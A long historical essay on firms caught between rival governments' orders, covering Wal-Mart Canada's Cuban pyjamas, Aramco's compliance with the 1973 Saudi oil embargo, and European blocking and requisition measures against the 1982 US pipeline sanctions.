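In 1997 Wal-Mart Canada took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves. *Instilling Some Order into the Confusion of U.S. Unilateral Economic Sanctions* (1997) cites newspaper headlines that help to date the dispute. On 6 March the Financial Post reported that Canada's trade minister, Art Eggleton, had warned the company, and by 14 March the headline was "U.S. Erupts over Cuban Pajamas".

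Customers also put pressure on Wal-Mart. The Foreign Service Journal reprints a letter from a Canadian who had stopped shopping there and wrote that "if you do business here then you go by the rules". The company therefore had a commercial reason as well as a legal one to put the pyjamas back on sale, and may not have acted only from fear of a fine.

The US government appears not to have dropped the case, although the journal reported that both governments then did. In April 2003 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) published a list of penalties showing that Wal-Mart Stores of Arkansas had settled an alleged breach of the Cuban regulations for $50,000. BBC News linked the settlement to pyjamas that a customer had found in a Wal-Mart store and that the company had reported to OFAC in 1997. Neither source mentions Canada, but this is very probably the same case because the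 goods and the year match closely.

Wal-Mart's choice still looks financially sensible. The group paid $50,000 in the United States, and the Canadian subsidiary avoided a possible fine many times larger. It is unclear, though, whether the settlement was for restocking, because OFAC lists the offence only as "dealing in property", which could equally refer to the original sales.

### A heavy penalty that nobody has paid

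The Government of Canada's *Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act* (1985) allows severe penalties for disobeying an order. A company can be fined up to C$1.5 million, the amount Wal-Mart's subsidiary risked. An individual can be fined up to C$150,000, imprisoned for up to five years, or both. If prosecutors choose the simpler summary procedure, the maximum fines are a tenth as large and the maximum prison term is two years. Canadian courts can also try someone who disobeyed an order while outside Canada.

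Before any trial, the attorney general must consent to the prosecution, which makes it a political decision about relations with the United States as well as a legal one. The government must also have served the order on the accused, normally by handing it to a manager or officer of the company. If the order covers a whole class of companies and personal delivery is impractical, a court can approve another method. Until the order has been served in one of these ways, a company that follows the American embargo has not committed the offence, even though the order covers its conduct.

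There is no publicly known case of a prosecution under the order, which fits the defence lawyers' inability to name one in *Brodie*.

The United States has enforced its Cuba embargo in Canada, though modestly. Citicorp Vendor Finance, a company in Toronto, paid $7,379.91 to settle a case over contracts with Cuban entities in 2001 and 2002, according to OFAC. The company had reported the contracts to the American authorities itself. The dealings in the Honda case were worth only about $277,000. The carmaker's Canadian subsidiary had checked its customers against an American blacklist but had not screened for Cuba as a country. JD Supra suggests that the subsidiary may have chosen, perhaps reasonably, to follow Canadian law.

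A manager who compares these records will see a small but definite risk in trading with Cuba and a large but untested one in refusing. The safest course is to refuse quietly, much as Brewster's advice implied in 1960. A shop that never orders Cuban pyjamas attracts no attention, whereas Wal-Mart got into trouble because it removed goods already on sale for a reason that was widely known.

The order can influence companies even without prosecutions. Wal-Mart reversed its decision after a minister's warning, without being charged. Other subsidiaries may have shown the order to their parent companies and carried on trading, but those cases would be as hard to trace as the quiet refusals. Still, the law seems to work mainly when a refusal becomes public and a minister is willing to press the company.

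The government could make the threat more definite by addressing an order to a single company, as the Act allows, which would remove any doubt about who had to obey. The Act is not limited to Cuba, and Unifor (2025), a Canadian trade union, pointed out in a memo on responses to US tariffs that the Act defines foreign measures very broadly. But the power to block foreign measures does not let the government order the company to make a sale.

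## Aramco, 1973: Saudi Arabia orders an American company to cut off the United States

In October 1973 Saudi Arabia ordered the Arabian American Oil Company, known as Aramco, to stop sending oil to the United States, and the company obeyed. In the Canadian and Latin American disputes, it was Washington that wanted to stop a sale, while the host state wanted it to go ahead.

### An American company on Saudi soil

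Aramco grew out of a concession that Saudi Arabia granted to Standard Oil of California in 1933. In 1973 it produced almost all of the country's oil. It was a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in Dhahran, near the Gulf coast. In November of that year, Stars and Stripes (1973), a newspaper for the American armed forces, listed Aramco's owners as the Saudi government with 25 per cent, Standard Oil of California, Texaco and Exxon with 22.5 per cent each, and Mobil with 7.5 per cent.

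Unlike Fruehauf-France and Ford of Canada, Aramco was an American company, which gave Washington a very strong claim to direct it. But Saudi Arabia controlled the territory, owned a quarter of the company and could take away its concession.

The four American parent companies bought the crude, refined it and sold it around the world. So an order about where Saudi oil could go had to bind them too, although their head offices were in the United States.

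### What King Faisal ordered

In May 1973, months before the embargo, King Faisal threatened to nationalise Aramco unless American policy towards Israel changed, and Aramco's four parent companies began a campaign to weaken US support for Israel. JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974), a news agency report, based this account on testimony that a Senate subcommittee on multinational corporations had just released. Frank Jungers, Aramco's president, recalled in Frontline's *Frank Jungers*, a 2003 television interview, that he toured the United States and put the king's case to the heads of 33 large companies.

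Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, and the United States began flying military supplies to Israel the following week. On 17 October the Arab oil states agreed to cut production by at least 5 per cent a month until Israel withdrew from the territories it had occupied. Saudi Arabia chose an immediate cut of 10 per cent but at first rejected a total embargo on the United States. It changed course after President Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, according to the Defense Department history *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*. The kingdom announced the embargo on 20 October. Aramco received its formal instruction the next day, according to the shipping news site Marine Link.

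The CIA, in *The Current State of the Arab Oil Embargo* (1973), worked out what these orders meant for Aramco's output, in barrels a day:

| Part of the reduction | Barrels a day |
|---|---|
| The 10 per cent cut | 820,000 |
| Oil that had been reaching the United States, directly or through foreign refineries | 800,000 |
| Growth that Aramco had planned and now had to give up | 700,000 |
| Total | 2,320,000 |

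Aramco had planned to produce about 8.9 million barrels a day by the end of November, so the cut would leave it about a quarter short. Compared with its output at the time, the reduction was closer to a fifth.

Saudi Arabia also divided its customers into groups. Seven "friendly" countries, including France, Spain and, "for the moment", Britain, were to receive as much as they had imported on average in 1973. Other buyers had to share the cut. Arab embargoes covered the Netherlands, Portugal and South Africa as well as the United States. The Saudis soon extended the ban to fuel for the American armed forces and, according to the Defense Department's history, told the oil companies to cooperate or face nationalisation.

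Jungers recalled that Faisal summoned him to Riyadh and said, "You are going to do it", without using the word "nationalisation". Jungers then told the four parents that they had no choice, because the alternative was nationalisation. The two accounts differ on how the Saudis delivered the threat, but the parents had already heard it openly in May.

### How Aramco enforced the embargo

Before the war, Jungers had argued to King Faisal that an embargo would not work, because Saudi oil might go to a refinery in a third country and Aramco could not tell where the petrol and heating oil went after that. Once Faisal decided to impose an embargo anyway, Jungers had to solve that problem.

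Aramco's own staff did most of the policing, through a small team that followed every cargo. A tanker could load only after the company knew its exact destination and its arrival and departure times, and the team checked that the ship was empty when it came back. Jungers's memoirs, quoted by Marine Link, describe a further duty to certify "that each barrel went to its intended destination". The oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, worked with the king on the list of countries and could relax the restrictions for a government that changed its policy.

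The system depended on the parent companies, since they or independent owners controlled the ships. Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who analysed the embargo for the Senate subcommittee, thought the small number of companies had made it much easier for the Saudis to enforce. He testified that enforcement would have been harder if a hundred buyers had each sent their own tankers.

Saudi Arabia also had an easier task than the French court in the Fruehauf case, which had to get trailers built. Faisal only wanted to keep oil in the ground or off certain ships. If the Americans had refused, he could have done this by posting soldiers at the loading terminal, much as a Gulf state today could shut down an American-run AI campus by cutting its power. Unlike a democratic government ordering a requisition, he needed no statute, and he had no reason to expect a challenge in court.

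### What Washington asked for

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger met the heads of the oil companies on 26 October. The State Department's *Minutes of the Secretary of State's Staff Meeting* record what his officials discussed shortly beforehand. William Casey, the department's senior economic official, said some countries thought the United States could direct the companies' shipments because the companies were American. He believed that Washington could do this only "to a very marginal degree", and that the repercussions would outweigh the gain. He also wanted to warn the companies not to give the impression that they were diverting other countries' oil to America.

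Casey suggested asking the oilmen for information and advice, and otherwise asking them to keep quiet. Kissinger agreed on the last point, saying "I want them to shut up." Two days earlier, according to a White House *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), he had planned to tell them that the government would protect their interests but that they must not "egg on the Arabs". Nobody at the staff meeting proposed ordering Aramco to load a ship for the United States. Officials favoured a waiver of antitrust law so that the companies could discuss rearranging their supplies, preferably without publicity.

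The parent companies accepted informal requests of this kind. When Kissinger heard that Exxon's chairman, Kenneth Jamieson, might be pushing West Germany towards rationing, he had a colleague tell Jamieson to calm down. A note to the State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* reports that Kissinger also telephoned Jamieson that evening, and that Jamieson promised to take the line Kissinger suggested.

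The most direct request was for navy fuel. Jungers said that Nixon asked Exxon and Mobil for help and they sent him to see the president. He told Nixon that no one could get around the king's orders, then flew back and asked Faisal for an exception. Faisal replied, "God help you", which Jungers took as permission to supply the fleet as long as he didn't get caught. He recalled that the oil "did get to where it belonged".

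According to *Saudi Position on Lifting the Oil Embargo* (Saunders, 1974), a White House memo to Kissinger, Yamani promised the deputy defence secretary on 7 December that the Sixth Fleet would get an extra 100,000 barrels a day. Three weeks later he denied having made a firm commitment. He had raised the matter with the king twice, got no answer the second time, and was "taking silence as assent".

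The arrangement then broke down because Jungers told too many people. The American ambassador, James Akins (1974), reported on 21 January in *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State* that Yamani had wanted the transfers kept out of all books in Saudi Arabia, but Jungers had told the oil ministry's local staff that Yamani had ordered the deliveries. One of them flew to Europe to ask Yamani, who denied ordering them, and the deliveries stopped. Akins complained that Aramco had not told the embassy about the decision.

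Some oil may have reached the fleets before or after January. But Akins's cable indicates that the plan failed at least for a time, and it is better evidence than an interview given thirty years later. On either account, the American president got an exception only by asking the Saudi king for one, through the head of an American company.

### The powers Washington did not use

The US government could have tried formally ordering Aramco's American parent companies to supply the oil. The companies and their executives were within reach of American courts, and the Trading with the Enemy Act offered a possible legal basis. But the companies could not have complied, so the order would not have produced any oil. If Aramco had tried to load a tanker for New Jersey, Saudi Arabia could have stopped the ship and seized Aramco. Washington could then have fined Exxon for not delivering the oil, but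 Exxon would no longer have controlled it.

Trade pressure looked weak too. The United States could have withheld drilling equipment, but that would have hurt oil production when it wanted more oil. The agriculture secretary said halting food shipments would be "completely impractical", according to *Fuel crisis* (2023), a reprint of 1973 reports from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Soviet Union was one obvious alternative supplier.

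Defence Secretary James Schlesinger considered using force and thought Abu Dhabi was the best target. In late October he put the chance of occupying "crucial states" at perhaps 10 per cent if diplomacy failed. But the United States had no combat-ready troops in the region, and in January 1974 Schlesinger still called the contingency plan poor. An aircraft carrier sailed towards the Arabian Sea, and Kissinger warned publicly on 21 November of possible countermeasures, but neither step ended the embargo.

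Washington did use compulsory powers at home. The embargo had deprived the armed forces of about 300,000 barrels a day, nearly half their supply, so the Pentagon invoked a little-used law that gave it priority over civilian buyers of domestic oil. American suppliers had to comply because their oil was in the United States.

Aramco therefore did not defy the US government in the legal sense. No known directive required it to go on supplying American customers, so it had no need to plead foreign sovereign compulsion in an American court. It obeyed Saudi Arabia against US interests, and the US government chose not to forbid this. The case is weak evidence of what Aramco would have done if the two governments had given it conflicting binding orders, though the loss of its concession, which the king threatened, was a larger and more immediate danger than any likely American fine.

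Many Americans did not draw this distinction. Some accused Jungers of betraying his country, and opinion polls showed that the public blamed the oil companies more than the Arab governments. Exxon's 1973 profit of $2.5 billion, then a record for any corporation, added to the resentment.

### How the companies spread the shortage

Saudi Arabia could decide where Saudi oil went, but it had no authority over oil from Nigeria, Venezuela or Iran. The big oil companies bought from all of these countries, so they could send Arab oil to countries the Arab governments permitted and replace it with other oil in countries under embargo. The CIA had foreseen this rerouting on 24 October, but expected it to be harder than during the 1967 war, because Arab governments were policing the embargo more strictly and other producers had little spare capacity.

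The British journalist Anthony Sampson traced the reallocation in *The Reckoning*, using Senate testimony and interviews with executives. Exxon ran it from the 25th floor of its Manhattan headquarters, where a computer system tracked 500 tankers sailing between 65 countries. The general aim was for every country to lose about the same share of its supply, which Shell called "equal misery".

The Netherlands gained most clearly. Shell trebled its deliveries there from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, and the Dutch ended up no shorter of oil than the average customer. Stobaugh said the companies had "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent".

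The United States lost a somewhat larger share of its oil supply than other countries did. Its imports of Arab oil fell from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000 by February 1974, while imports from Iran rose only from 200,000 to 400,000. Total American supplies fell by 7.4 per cent. The CIA had estimated that Arab oil met 10 to 12 per cent of American consumption, counting fuel refined from it elsewhere, so oil from other sources probably made up some of the loss. Exxon and the other companies did not dare favour their home state, because they also had customers and property in other countries.

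Reallocation could not replace the oil that the Arab states had stopped producing. It mainly prevented them from choosing which countries would go without. Sampson thought longer or deeper cuts would have forced the companies into a much harder choice between Europe and America. They avoided that choice because the Arab states eased the restrictions on Europe around the end of 1973 and lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, after Kissinger had negotiated an Israeli withdrawal agreement with Egypt. In early November, according to Saunders, the Saudis had still been demanding that Israel return to its pre-1967 borders.

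### Britain's demand to BP and Shell

The British government did try to make its companies put their home state first. On 21 October Prime Minister Edward Heath summoned Sir Eric Drake of BP and Frank McFadzean of Shell to Chequers, his country residence, and insisted that they must not cut supplies to Britain. A miners' strike was looming, and Britain was on Saudi Arabia's list of friendly countries. Drake and McFadzean replied that their companies risked expropriation abroad if they did not treat their foreign customers fairly.

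Heath was angriest with Drake, because the government owned half of BP. Drake, who had taken legal advice, said he could obey only if the government told him in writing which other countries' supplies to cut. Heath backed down. Much of this account seems to come from Drake, who had good reason to remember himself as firm, but BP did not give Britain the protection that Heath wanted.

A written order would have made Heath answerable to France, West Germany or any other country that lost oil as a result. Casey had feared similar repercussions if Washington directed the American companies. Both governments had more legal power over their companies than they were willing to use, and owning half the shares in BP would not have spared the British government the political consequences of using it.

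Shell's position was different because it was half Dutch and the Netherlands was under embargo. Ministers kept pressing it, and a London newspaper complained that the Dutch were getting British oil. Geoffrey Chandler, Shell's head of government relations in London, told the BBC in December that favouring one country would be "suicide" for an international group unless governments agreed on how to share supplies.

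### Saudi Arabia buys the company

By obeying, Aramco's parent companies kept their place in Saudi Arabia for the moment, but they had little power left there. Time's *Shadow over Aramco* concluded that they had lost control over "every phase" of Aramco's operations, and Jungers already expected the Saudis to ask for a larger share. The government raised its stake to 60 per cent in 1974 and bought out the four parents in 1980. Unlike Cuba's seizures, this was a negotiated purchase, but the government had already threatened to nationalise the companies.

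Jungers remained in charge until 1978. In *Energy to the World*, a history that Aramco published, McMurray (2024) says Jungers was so involved in Saudi development that he sometimes acted against the American shareholders' wishes. Tension with the board they controlled was a major reason he resigned at 51. In November 1988 the government took full control and the company became Saudi Aramco, so Washington no longer had an American company running the oilfields that it could instruct.

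## The Soviet pipeline, 1982: the American ban and the European orders to deliver

In June 1982 Washington formally ordered companies in Western Europe not to deliver equipment they were making for a Soviet gas pipeline. France requisitioned the services of one American-owned company, and Britain forbade seven firms to comply with the American order. The West German and Italian governments encouraged their companies to deliver. In the Aramco case, by contrast, Washington never formally ordered the American owners to defy Saudi Arabia.

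### The pipeline and its American turbines

The pipeline was to run about 4,650 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to Uzhgorod, on the Soviet Union's western border, and other lines would carry the gas on from there. By mid-1982 West German, French and Austrian buyers had signed 25-year contracts, and Italy was still deciding. Hardt and Gold (1982), in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for the US Congress, put West Germany's share at 10.5 billion cubic metres a year and France's at 8 billion.

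According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), the Europeans mainly wanted to depend less on oil from OPEC, whose Arab members had imposed the embargo of 1973. The equipment orders also supported perhaps several tens of thousands of jobs in four countries during a severe recession. The West German and French governments had guaranteed bank loans to the Soviet Union for the equipment, which put public money at risk. The Reagan administration had opposed the project from the start because it feared that the Soviet Union could threaten to cut off Europe's gas in a crisis, and that gas sales would earn Moscow billions of dollars a year to spend on Western technology.

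Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs compressor stations to push it along. The Soviet pipeline was to have 41. The West German firm Mannesmann and the French firm Creusot-Loire would build 22 of them for $940 million, and Italy's state-owned Nuovo Pignone would build the other 19 for $560 million. Gas turbines burning fuel from the pipeline would drive the compressors.

All 125 turbines were to use the same 25-megawatt design by the American company General Electric (GE). Nuovo Pignone had orders for 57, AEG-Kanis of West Germany for 47 and John Brown Engineering, near Glasgow, for 21. None of the three was American-owned. They were licensees that paid GE for the right to use its design, and they bought the rotor, the spinning core of the turbine, from GE. A *New York Times* article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* valued GE's planned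 rotor sales to them at $175 million.

Alsthom-Atlantique of France was the only European company with both a licence and a factory to make the rotors. In November 1981 it had accepted a separate Soviet order for 40 sets.

Dresser France was the most exposed of the American-owned companies. It was to supply 21 compressors, using technology it had licensed in 1976 from its parent, Dresser Industries of Dallas. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) traces the ownership through a Liechtenstein holding company that held almost all of Dresser France's shares.

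### The ban of December 1981 and its gaps

Poland's communist government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible, and on 30 December the Commerce Department stopped American exports to it of equipment and technology for moving and refining oil and gas. Equipment for finding and producing them had needed a licence since 1978. GE could no longer ship its rotors, and the tractor maker Caterpillar lost a sale of 200 pipelaying machines. The Japanese firm Komatsu went ahead with sales of similar machines.

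The December rules forbade both export and re-export, so they formally covered American rotors already in Europe. But foreign subsidiaries could still sell the Soviet Union equipment that had not come from the United States. Foreign licensees could also sell what they made with American technology if the technology had left the United States before 30 December and they had not promised at the time to keep its products from the Soviet Union. Alsthom could therefore make rotors to replace GE's, and Dresser France could make its compressors.

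Officials at the Commerce Department wanted to close both gaps. They thought this would greatly improve the chances of delaying or blocking the pipeline, though they expected strong objections from allies and lasting damage to American business, because foreign customers might turn to other suppliers. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), an interagency paper dated 2 February, records the State Department's opposition. State argued that:

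- the United States was still trying to persuade its allies to adopt similar measures;
- an extension would be "extremely divisive" when European unemployment was so high;
- the legal authority over licensees was "murky", and the allies would contest the claim over subsidiaries as well;
- the allies thought it unfair to use the Polish crisis as an excuse to attack the pipeline.

The paper also mentions that American dockworkers had agreed to postpone any action, which made the decision less urgent. The Treasury was willing to impose any controls that could work, even without allied support, but feared that court rulings in allied countries might make these "totally unenforceable".

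### The extension of June 1982

Reagan chose the extension anyway on 18 June, less than two weeks after a summit at Versailles. American officials had said there that a European agreement to restrict cheap export credit for the Soviet Union would prevent further action against the pipeline. In his statement, Reagan cited the lack of progress in Poland.

The new regulations took effect on 22 June. They forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if it contained nothing American. They also forbade foreign licensees to export products made with American technology if the licensees were still paying for a licence or had agreed to follow US export rules, regardless of when they had acquired the technology. Companies that had signed Soviet contracts before any of these bans were not exempt. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the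 Limit* (Perlow, 1983) cites a Commerce Department estimate that the new regulations affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries.

The US government's own lawyers doubted that parts of the ban were legal. The Reagan Library's *Sanctions*, a file of declassified cables and memos, includes an August 1982 analysis giving the shared views of senior lawyers at the State, Defense, Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments. They could defend control over American goods after export, because buyers had known for at least twenty years that the United States claimed it. For technology exported without any condition of continued US control, they saw a "significant risk" that an American court would rule against the government. They also found no apparent support in international law for a claim over technology based only on its American origin.

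The controls on subsidiaries looked easier to justify. An earlier draft called them "clearly" within the export statute, though open to doubt under international law. The Supreme Court had just added to that doubt by treating a Japanese company's wholly owned subsidiary in New York as an American company under a treaty with Japan. By the same reasoning, France could plausibly say that an American-owned company in France was French.

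Washington's one other argument against Alsthom was that the company had promised, in its licence from GE, to comply with American export regulations. The lawyers thought this would achieve little. Breaking the regulations would breach the contract if they were valid, but the clause could not make them valid. GE would also struggle to prove that Alsthom's sale had harmed it, and a French court was very unlikely to stop a delivery that the French government wanted.

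### What the companies would have done on their own

The CIA concluded in early August that most of the four main suppliers would probably have obeyed the United States if their governments had not intervened. Three of the four were not even partly American-controlled, and a French state-owned company was the majority shareholder of the fourth, Alsthom. The ban could still hurt them because they all did other business with GE.

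Alsthom had the least reason to resist the American ban. Its Soviet contract was worth about $60 million, less than 3 per cent of a year's sales, and it had worked with GE for twenty years. Its executives considered the ban unenforceable, but the CIA thought they would probably have complied if the French government had not ordered them to deliver.

John Brown risked heavy losses whether or not it delivered the turbines. Losing the Soviet contract could cost it about $250 million and bankrupt its turbine subsidiary, which employed 1,700 people. If it defied the ban, an American blacklisting could force it to cancel two years of orders from other customers, because its turbines used only GE components. The company hoped that Washington would let it ship six turbines that already had GE rotors, and that Moscow would then release it from supplying the other 15. Its second choice was a British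 order to deliver, which might let it claim damages from the British government. The CIA believed John Brown would eventually have shipped the turbines even without an order.

### France requisitions Dresser France's services

On 22 July the French prime minister's office announced that French companies must honour their pipeline contracts and make the deliveries due in 1982 on time. The state owned Alsthom, so the government could influence it directly. Dresser France's American owner told it to stop work on the Soviet equipment.

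The government therefore used a 1959 law that, according to Hardt and Gold, allowed it to requisition a company's services "when it is necessary to assure the needs of the country". This was almost certainly the ordinance of 6 January 1959 on the requisition of goods and services. The French Government's *Décret no 91-42 du 14 janvier 1991* (1991) later cited that ordinance in allowing the state to requisition French airlines' services.

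Events moved quickly in the last week of August:

- On Monday 23 August the Ministry of Research and Industry issued the requisition order, which told Dresser France to complete and deliver the compressors. It had already finished three of the 21. The same day Dresser France and its parent sued the US Commerce Department in Washington to prevent penalties, as a later order by the judge, Green, records.
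- On 24 and 25 August the three compressors stayed on the quay at Le Havre while diplomats looked for a way out. The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* reported that France's two main opposition groups thought the requisition might be illegal.
- On Thursday 26 August, under close police supervision, workers loaded the crates onto the freighter Borodine, which sailed for Riga in Soviet Latvia. About two hours later the US government cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology.

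The opposition had grounds to dispute the word "needs", since the compressors were going to Siberia. The government could reply that France had contracted for gas from the pipeline and that French jobs depended on the work, but these needs were less direct than those a requisition law usually brings to mind. The French state had also put its authority behind the delivery. The industry minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, took legal responsibility for the company's actions, according to Papers Past's *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a New Zealand press report.

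Dresser France's employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed the French order. The defendants in *Brodie* later had no such specific, enforceable command. A government order also suited Dresser France because, unlike Fruehauf-France, it had hardly any outside shareholders who could sue to save the contract.

The US government alleged in the lawsuit that Dresser France had encouraged the French ministry to issue the order and had not tried to escape it. The company had a motive, because a requisition allowed it to keep its customer and gave it a defence in the United States, while the Dallas parent could point to its own instruction to stop.

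### Britain forbids companies to obey

The British government acted under the *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980*. The trade secretary first makes an order identifying foreign measures that threaten British trading interests. The secretary can then give directions "prohibiting compliance" with those measures, either to everyone doing business in Britain or to particular companies.

Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, took the first step on 30 June. The UK Government's *Protection of Trading Interests (US Reexport Control) Order 1982* (1982) named the parts of the American regulations that affected exports from Britain. It did not yet require companies to do anything. According to Hansard (1982), the official record of debates, a minister told parliament in July that the order was "an essential legal preliminary" and did not release British firms from their contracts.

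On 2 August Cockfield gave directions to John Brown Engineering and three American-owned companies: Smith International (North Sea), Baker Oil Tools (United Kingdom) and AAF. All four had signed their contracts before the American embargo. Cockfield said in his statement (Hansard, 1982) that he had limited the action to these firms because he had "no wish to escalate this dispute". Another peer estimated that about 3,000 jobs were at risk. Cockfield also complained that the United States was still selling large quantities of grain to the Soviet Union while expecting its allies to bear the cost of the pipeline sanctions.

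The government sent further directions to Andrew Corporation and the Walter Kidde Company on 10 September, and to Seaco Sales and Service (North Sea) on 2 November, according to a list in Hansard (1993).

Like other blocking statutes, the Act gave the government no power to make a company build or ship anything, although Hardt and Gold, like the CIA, wrote that Britain had ordered companies to honour their contracts. John Brown could still have refused to deliver for a commercial reason, but it would have found one hard to invent, since the turbines were finished and the customer wanted them. The directions therefore had nearly the same effect as an order to deliver, at least for finished goods.

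The penalties were lighter than those in Canada's later law. A company that knowingly disobeyed could be fined, with no upper limit in the higher courts, but nobody could go to prison. In England, only the trade secretary could prosecute without the attorney general's consent.

### West Germany, Italy and Japan

Chancellor Helmut Schmidt said on 9 July that West Germany would stick to the agreements its companies had made, but his government maintained that it had no authority to force AEG-Kanis to deliver its turbines or to stop it from delivering them. The company was still undecided on 3 August and wanted to talk to the economics minister first. Its contract was worth about $250 million, and its parent, AEG-Telefunken, was close to collapse. AEG-Telefunken sought protection from its creditors on 9 August, but its chairman said the first two turbines would still go out in September. The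 government was already helping to rescue the group with loan guarantees, so its approval mattered even though it gave no order.

West Germany had obeyed the United States in a similar dispute in 1962, when three German steel companies agreed to sell the Soviet Union large-diameter pipe for an oil pipeline. After American pressure and a NATO resolution, the German government barred them from delivering, while Britain, Italy and Japan continued to supply the Soviet Union. According to a newspaper report that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, the Soviet Union then started making pipe of this size itself and was producing 600,000 tons a year by 1965. The American embargo had worked on the German companies because their own government enforced it, which Schmidt's government was unwilling to do in 1982.

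Italy's position was less clear. On 24 July the foreign minister, Emilio Colombo, said Italy would honour the signed contracts. The leader of a small party in the governing coalition objected and threatened to bring the government down. Colombo then said he had meant only the equipment contracts, not the purchase of gas. Italian diplomats assured American officials that nobody had instructed Nuovo Pignone to disobey the American ban. The company called cancellation an "economic disaster", since the contract was worth up to a year and a half of its sales.

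Some press reports at the end of August said that West Germany and Italy had ordered their companies to proceed. The CIA's account from early August is more precise and describes encouragement in West Germany and an ambiguous promise in Italy. The companies in both countries shipped equipment anyway:

| Host state | What the government did | First main shipment |
|---|---|---|
| France | Requisitioned Dresser France's services | Three compressors, 26 August |
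| Italy | Said that Italy would honour equipment contracts | Two turbines from Nuovo Pignone, by early September |
| Britain | Forbade John Brown to comply with the US ban | Six turbines, 9 September |
| West Germany | Encouraged AEG-Kanis and said it could not intervene | Two turbines, by early October |

A binding order was therefore not essential to get the companies to deliver. Nuovo Pignone and AEG-Kanis badly needed the money, their customer was threatening penalties, and they knew their governments would not punish them for delivering. The Italian state also owned Nuovo Pignone and could make its wishes known without a formal order.

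Japanese companies appeared willing to comply with the June rules, which affected equipment for a joint oil and gas project with the Soviet Union off Sakhalin. The Japanese government said in July that the project would continue but that the American action would delay it by at least a year. Japan could comply with these rules and still profit from the wider embargo, because Komatsu had orders for 900 pipelaying machines.

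### Parts already in Europe and parts still to come

The European shipments used equipment that was finished or nearly finished. GE had sent about 20 rotor sets to Europe before the December ban. John Brown had six of them, so it could ship six turbines in September. Neither a British direction nor a French requisition could secure the rotors for John Brown's other 15 turbines, because GE made them in the United States and American customs officers could stop their export.

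Alsthom offered a partial way around this. It had GE's drawings and specifications and could make rotors without further American help. But its order for 40 sets and the 20 sets in Europe would together equip only 60 of the 125 turbines. It could not increase production much without an expensive factory expansion, and other turbine makers had already rejected its rotors as too costly.

Dresser France depended less on continuing supplies. Its parent had transferred the compressor technology years before. After the US government cut the subsidiary off, a senior vice president of the parent said that the restrictions "won't affect the pipeline order at all". That may have been bravado, but it is consistent with the company making the compressors in France. Its other products and customers were more vulnerable.

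AEG-Kanis told American diplomats that its agreement with GE covered several sizes of turbine, so a dispute over the pipeline turbines could disrupt production of the others. The host state could protect the Soviet contract but could not make GE keep working with AEG-Kanis.

The Soviet Union did not strictly need all 125 turbines. The power needed to pump gas through a pipeline rises faster than the volume carried, so a pipeline with well under its full power can still carry most of its planned volume. The CIA calculated that a partly equipped pipeline could deliver about 25 billion cubic metres a year, some 85 per cent of its design capacity and more than the Europeans had contracted to buy. Existing pipelines also had room for the first deliveries in 1984.

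Soviet factories could also supply turbines, though much worse ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline*, which argued for keeping the sanctions, claimed that Soviet turbines needed an overhaul every 800 hours, compared with every 20,000 for GE's. The CIA agreed that they wore out far sooner. It expected the sanctions to delay deliveries at nearly full volume through the new line by about a year, whereas the administration spoke publicly of a delay of up to two years.

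The CIA thought the most likely solution was for Alsthom to make the 40 rotors. An Alsthom executive told the American ambassador in July that the first was not due until October 1983, and that the company could sell the rotors to other customers if the Soviet sale became impossible. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. France therefore never had to force Alsthom to deliver rotors it had not yet built, which would have put Alsthom at risk of losing the American partner whose designs it relied on.

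## The Soviet pipeline, 1982: penalties, court rulings and settlement

When three compressors for the pipeline left Le Havre on 26 August 1982, the Commerce Department punished the companies behind the shipment. Its hearing commissioner issued temporary denial orders that day against Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, the contractor that had bought the compressors. Four more orders followed as other companies shipped turbines. According to Appleton, they named Nuovo Pignone on 4 September, John Brown on 9 September, and AEG-Kanis and the contractor Mannesmann on 5 October. The American Society of International Law reprinted the orders under the title *International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982), although only Dresser France, of the six companies, had an American parent.

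### What the denial orders prohibited

The order against Dresser France revoked its American export licences. It also barred the company, in the wording Perlow quotes, from taking part "directly or indirectly, in any manner or capacity" in transactions involving goods or technical data exported from the United States. Dresser Industries in Dallas could therefore no longer send drawings or specifications to its French subsidiary.

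The order bound other companies too. In an August 1982 memo held by the Reagan Library, government lawyers explained that nobody, "wherever located", may deal in American goods or technology with a company under a denial order. A German supplier with American valves in its warehouse therefore could not sell them to Dresser France without risking a penalty of its own.

The lawyers preferred this method to prosecution, which required strong proof. The Commerce Department could issue a temporary denial order without hearing the company first, and only had to show that the order would help enforce the export rules. Dresser France replied that the order against it would not help, because it already had all the American technology it needed for the Soviet contract. If so, the order punished the company and warned others, but could not stop the remaining 18 compressors.

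Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige estimated that the orders would cost Dresser France, Creusot-Loire, John Brown and Nuovo Pignone between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million because they could no longer supply these customers. The sanctions ended within three months, so the actual losses were probably much smaller.

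### Why Washington narrowed the orders

The two orders against French companies at first covered every kind of American product. On 7 September the department limited them to equipment and technology for oil and gas, and the other companies faced only this narrower ban. Secretary of State George Shultz had recommended the change when John Brown was about to ship its turbines, in a memo to President Reagan that is also in the Reagan Library's file. According to Perlow, officials worried that a full ban would severely damage John Brown, which was already in financial trouble, and embarrass Reagan's ally Margaret Thatcher. Shultz also did not want to treat the French companies more harshly than the British one.

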